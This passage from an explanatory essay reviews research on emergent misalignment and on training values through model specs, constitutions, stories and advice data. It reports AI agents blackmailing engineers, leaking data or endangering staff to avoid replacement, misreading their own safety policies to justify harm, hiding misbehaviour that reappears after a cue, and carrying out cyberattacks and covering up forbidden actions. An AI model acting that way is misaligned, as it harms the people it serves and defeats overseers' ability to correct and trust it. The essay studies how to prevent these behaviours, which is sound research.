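The character explanation has the most support from studies of models' internals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features that researchers can try to interpret, and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment more than any other. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened similar features in models that had not been trained on bad data, and up to 62% of the models' answers were misaligned. When they searched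 a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories would explain why a model connects bad financial advice with a wish to rule people, since the same characters often show both.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rejects this explanation. If fine-tuning gave every model the same evil persona, the internal direction for misalignment should be the same whatever the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Soligo and colleagues had found that different datasets lead to the same direction, but in the later study,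 the datasets with similar directions also had similar formats. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as code, the old and new directions in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46. Function vectors also depend on the format of the examples.

The paper's other argument is weaker. It compares fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil, and reports that only the fine-tuned ones behaved worse on prompts closer to the training data. For the prompted models, the average correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.08. But this average combines −0.66 in one model with +0.69 in another, so prompted personas were not uniform either. A fine-tuned model could also have learned a character that appears more readily in some contexts than in others. These results count against a complete and permanent change of character, which the findings on conditional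 misalignment had already made unlikely. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it accounts for all of the model's behaviour.

Pattern continuation explains the gap between examples and documents well, since only the examples give the model something to continue. It also explains why Qwen3 Max answered in code. But an answer about loneliness shares no topic and few words with reckless financial advice, so to continue the pattern there, a model has to recognise recklessness as what the earlier answers have in common, which is already rule induction. Continuing literal patterns also can't explain how a birthplace and a taste in music lead to bad opinions.

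The conflict explanation fits the effect of telling a model to put safety first, but the other two would predict the same effect, because the instruction is both evidence that the speaker is careful and a reason to stop continuing the pattern. More specific evidence for a conflict comes from reasoning in which models recognised a danger and then ignored it. A conflict can explain why a model gives in to the examples, but it has to be combined with one of the other explanations to account for why the model extends bad advice about finance to other subjects.

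Models may also know that they are playing a part. Berczi says that models given the biographical details realise that the user wants them to adopt a persona, then try to work out which one. According to Berczi and colleagues, early experiments suggest that personas from fine-tuning are less like role-play. The difference may not matter to someone who follows the resulting advice.

The explanations are compatible, and the most plausible account combines them. A model infers something general from the examples, often a type of speaker, and this determines what it does on new topics. Cues such as tags, code formatting or a blank space for an answer affect whether it applies what it inferred, and safety training makes harmful answers less likely. This would explain why the same model can extend bad advice to subjects its examples never mentioned, yet behave well when the same words are presented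 as a document. The effects of these factors differ between models. Gemini continued harmful advice from a tool almost as readily as it continued its own earlier answers, while Grok almost never continued the tool's advice, so testing one model gives little evidence about which cues will matter in another.

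## Training values by example and by explanation

Examples of good behaviour fit more than one rule, just as examples of bad financial advice do. Developers can try to settle which rule a model learns by also explaining why the behaviour is good. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by giving two models different reasons for the same opinions about cheese.

### The same cheeses for different reasons

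The opinions came from chat transcripts in which an assistant, for example, prefers cream cheese to Brie. Someone who values affordability or favours American things might share this preference. The transcripts are also consistent with a taste in cheese that reflects no broader value.

Li and colleagues wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave. One attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on varied synthetic documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. They call this stage model spec midtraining because it comes between pre-training and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

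The first model then consistently preferred more affordable items in subjects the transcripts hadn't covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents might have taught these values by themselves, so Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and general instruction data, without the cheese transcripts. These models showed the values less strongly, so the transcripts contributed too.

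A learner that weighs hypotheses would behave this way. Suppose that, after reading about affordability, it assigns four possible accounts of its preferences the probabilities in the second column below. It then sees five cheese choices. Each of the first three accounts predicts all five, while a learner with no relevant preference would match them by chance one time in 32.

| Account of the preferences | After the documents | Probability of the five choices | After the examples |
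|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 10% | 1 | 67.8% |
| Pro-American values | 1% | 1 | 6.8% |
| A taste for these cheeses only | 1% | 1 | 6.8% |
| No relevant preference | 88% | 1/32 | 18.6% |

The ten-to-one ratio between affordability and pro-American values comes entirely from the documents. The examples can't change it, because both values predict the choices equally well. But the examples raise the probability of affordability from 10% to about 68%, because they make it unlikely that there is no preference. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the analogy shows how examples can strengthen a value without indicating which value it is.

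### An agent that may be replaced

Preferences about cheese and fashion require no sacrifice from a model, so Li and colleagues also tested agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent acts unethically to protect itself or its goals. In their test, the model handles a company's email, and some of the messages indicate that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking the company's data or putting an employee in danger.

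The spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can undermine good judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations in which the assistant gave a single answer in line with the spec, and none involved a long task with tools.

Li and colleagues compared midtraining plus fine-tuning with a version of deliberative alignment, a method that fine-tunes a model on answers together with the reasoning that led to them:

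| Model | Harmful actions at the start | After fine-tuning with reasoning | After midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the number of examples the models needed to reach the same result. Without written reasoning in the examples, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer and Qwen3-32B about 60 times fewer. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B needed about 10 times fewer. But when Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B up to 80,000 examples with reasoning, misbehaviour on this test fell almost to zero with or without midtraining.

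The test had an unfamiliar format but a familiar subject, since the spec discusses fear of termination and the model faces replacement in the test. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a principle learned from documents and short chats to a long task with tools, where surface matching would probably fail. It is weaker evidence that the model would apply the principle to subjects the spec doesn't discuss.

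### Rules, subrules and reasons

Specs differ in how much they explain. Some give a model clear rules, while others are meant to cultivate judgement that it can apply in new situations. Li and colleagues link this choice to some of the differences between OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They tested its effects with three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second added reasons for each rule, and the third added many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

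Both longer specs reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. The reasons had a clearer advantage over the subrules in preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful action:

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

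Suppose an agent has a rule to protect users from harm. If it is about to be replaced, it might argue that users will suffer without it, so the rule requires it to stop the replacement. A subrule can forbid this argument if someone anticipated it. A reason, for example that an agent under threat is a poor judge of its own importance, counts against many similar arguments. It also helps show which reading of the rule was intended.

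Most of the evidence for reasons over subrules comes from Qwen2.5, because the two specs were only two percentage points apart in Qwen3. The experiment also added either reasons or subrules to a set of rules and didn't test reasons alone, so it doesn't support replacing rules with general appeals to good judgement.

### Ten thousand correct refusals

In fictional tests in 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, an example of agentic misalignment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

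Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots, scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take the unethical option. Training on these reduced misbehaviour across three honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right action in a situation very similar to those in the tests.

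The researchers then changed how the assistant explained its actions. When generating the answers, they added an instruction to the prompt, for example to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and they removed it before training, as in context distillation. In an answer written without such an instruction, an AI that inspects ships' propellers behaves well but gives no ethical reasons. It analyses the urgency of its work and the faults of a rival system, and leaves the rival alone. In an answer written with one, an AI that could falsify performance data also behaves well, but it works through its ethical obligations and criticises the measure its employer uses before deciding to object through proper channels.

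| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, filtered for good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

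The ethical reasoning may not explain the whole fall from 15% to 3%. The first set of answers was closer to what the model would have written anyway, and training on text that a model already predicts well changes its weights little. Answers written under a special instruction would have been harder to predict. Still, the weak result from 10,000 correct refusals shows that training on many good actions isn't enough.

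### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The advice data in the last row are the most informative about generalisation. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and asks what to do. The assistant gives advice but faces no dilemma of its own, has no tools and is not threatened with replacement. Yet 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

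The content of the assistant's answers mattered far more to the data's effectiveness than their setting in ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Leaving out a similar revision of the users' questions made almost no difference.

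The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a separate audit that covers a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios resembling the honeypots improved honeypot scores but did not reduce misalignment on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. After Anthropic trained it on synthetic honeypots, it almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

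Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on a test can be risky because it hides a problem without solving it. A low score would then show only that the model had learned how to behave in similar scenarios. Emergent misalignment poses the same danger because it can disappear from answers to ordinary test questions and return after a cue.

More variety also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took chat tasks used for reinforcement learning, left the users' requests unchanged, and added varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were of no use for those requests. Honeypot scores improved somewhat faster than with the plain chats. The effect is small, but it fits the experiments with small networks, in which varying an irrelevant feature made it harder to learn a shortcut based on that feature.

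### What changes with the name

A model that has learned a principle about blackmail or sabotage should apply it whatever the prompt calls the AI. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with a scenario in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, but much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name. Its safety training evidently affected how it acts as Claude more than how it acts as AIs in general.

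Kutasov and colleagues tried to change what the model expected of other AIs by training its base version on fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution. Some stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, with narration describing its thoughts. None were about blackmail or the other honeypots. After training on 14 million tokens of stories and then fine-tuning only on general chats, the model misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

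Documents taught the constitution's content better than chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn most facts from documents in pre-training. A model trained on a chat that contains a new fact may not learn the fact, but instead learn that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about that topic.

A model could memorise the constitution without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this by comparing models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. The models that remembered more about the constitution also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions about values, and they committed blackmail less often. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had partly internalised the constitution. But the amount of training varied too, so more documents could have improved memory and conduct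 separately. In another part of the work, reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended scores, which suggests that a model can know the document better without following it more closely.

The models also answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues infer that the models don't fully identify with Claude. The gap remained after they added examples of good answers, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it.

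### Values that change together

Training a model on one value in a constitution can weaken another. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training for warmth and empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. Liu and colleagues measured how training on single values from Claude's constitution affects other values. Their transfer score is negative when training weakens a value, and its size is the share of the model's earlier adherence that was lost.

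For example, suppose a model has an honesty score of 0.8, and training on empathy lowers it to 0.6. The transfer score from empathy to honesty is

$$G = \frac{0.6 - 0.8}{0.8} = -0.25$$

The model has lost a quarter of its adherence to honesty. A score of −1 would mean that it no longer favoured honesty in any of the tests. Liu and colleagues calculated these scores from 11,188 conflicts, each between two values, and arranged them in a matrix with a row for each trained value and a column for each measured value.

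The values' written descriptions predicted this matrix much less well than the models' internal activity did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the meaning of a value hardly matters, because Liu and colleagues used a separate, small language model to compare the descriptions by turning them into vectors, which are a crude measure of meaning. But the crude measure can't fully explain the poor predictions, because the same small model made better ones from examples of behaviour.

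The pattern of similarities between values was much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. The models may have learned from similar text which traits usually go together. Liu and colleagues grouped a larger list of 266 values by the activity they produce and found four clusters: supporting people's relationships and emotional growth, reasoning rigorously, looking after society's long-term welfare, and behaving with integrity.

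They then tested whether models keep to a set of values more robustly when the values are coherent. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. For each set, they inserted text that violated the values into the model's earlier answers and checked whether the model returned to the values afterward. Sets whose values produced more similar internal activity in the model were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't reliably predict robustness. This fits the idea that models learn values partly as traits of a character, since a coherent character would be harder to dislodge than an arbitrary collection of principles. But a correlation of 0.43 leaves most of the variation in robustness unexplained.

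### When the effect fades

Midtraining has failed in other experiments. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar in size to the company's o4-mini reasoning model on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well. A second copy received the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly, and a third received neither set. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

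On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences mostly disappeared on tests less like the documents, and in tests with tools the models' average scores were about the same. In chats, both kinds of documents tended to improve behaviour compared with no documents, and the model trained on documents about bad AIs did best on one test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that either kind of text may make alignment more salient to a model, but doesn't have a good explanation for why the documents about bad AIs came out ahead on that test.

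Differences in later training may explain why this seems to conflict with the success of Anthropic's stories. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefits of constitution documents survived reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The benefits persisted, and combining the two methods gave a better model than either alone. OpenAI's later training instead rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. Documents may have a lasting effect only if later training gives the model some practice in the behaviour they describe. OpenAI also used different documents, which were short fictional scenarios and news-style accounts rather than explanations of a model spec.

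*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) supports this account with models of 10 to 100 billion parameters. When the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, as in the cheese experiment, a midtrained model followed its charter, a document like a model spec, 90% of the time. Midtraining worked less well when the documents described a behaviour but neither they nor the fine-tuning data included direct examples of it. An explanation can therefore determine how a model generalises from ambiguous examples, but it is a weak substitute for direct examples.

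Anthropic's more recent experience is also less encouraging than its honeypot results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have behaved in unwanted ways outside fictional tests, including carrying out cyberattacks on real systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

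This is a judgement from a post about research priorities, not an experimental result. But it comes from the company that reported the gains, seven months later and with stronger models. Kutasov and colleagues had worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and warned that their methods might become less effective as models grow more capable. The two accounts are also compatible, because teaching reasons can generalise much better than showing correct actions and still leave large gaps, particularly in situations unlike any of the tests.

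### A principle or a character

Two kinds of learning could explain the gains. The model may have learned a principle, such as not evading legitimate oversight, and applied it where relevant. Or it may have learned to play a better character and do what it predicts that character would do. The advice data fit both explanations. A principle about oversight applies equally to a user's dilemma and the model's own, and a character who gives thoughtful ethical advice is also unlikely to blackmail an engineer.

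The cheese experiment doesn't separate these two explanations either. A model that prefers affordable cheese, furniture and clothes could be applying a principle or acting like a thrifty person. The second model generalized from cheese to political opinions, which may be even easier to explain as acting like a familiar type of patriot.

Changing the AI's name gives somewhat clearer evidence, because a principle about sabotage shouldn't depend on the name. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour did change with the name, which favours the character explanation. But Kutasov and colleagues present that result as a fault in the older training. Testing whether the newer methods teach a principle would require comparing the difference between names before and after training on advice or constitution documents. If misbehaviour fell equally for every name, that would suggest the model had learned something about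 how AIs in general should act. The model still differs in what it attributes to Claude and to itself, which suggests that the newer training hasn't completely removed the dependence on character.

Reading a model's reasoning could help, for instance by showing whether it mentions the relevant principle, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Even when a model does write out a reason, it may do so just because the character would be expected to say it.

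A harsher test is to reward a trained model for misbehaving and see how much of its training survives. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines models rewarded in this way. They are first taught a constitution through synthetic documents, then through answers written with the constitution in the prompt, and finally through rewards from a judge that checks answers against it. If a model resisted the bad rewards, that would show that its training was durable. Resistance wouldn't by itself show what the model had learned, because a model could resist due to either a firmly held principle or a stable character.

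A more direct test would combine the cheese experiment with the change of name, using reasons that don't suggest different types of person. Suppose two models learn from the same examples to ask before deleting a file. One model's documents explain that a deleted file may be impossible to recover, and the other's that files may belong to someone else. Both sets of documents describe the same careful assistant. The two reasons, and general caution without either reason, then make different predictions:

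| File to delete | Reason: may be impossible to recover | Reason: may belong to someone else | General caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's file, with a secure backup | Deletes it | Asks first | Asks first |
| The assistant's own draft, with no backup | Asks first | Deletes it | Asks first |

If the models behaved as the two middle columns predict, their shared character couldn't explain the difference between them. The experimenters could then repeat the test with a different name for the AI. If the difference remained, each model would have learned a principle that it applies under either name. If the difference disappeared, the principle would depend on the character, and a prompt that replaced the character could remove the principle.
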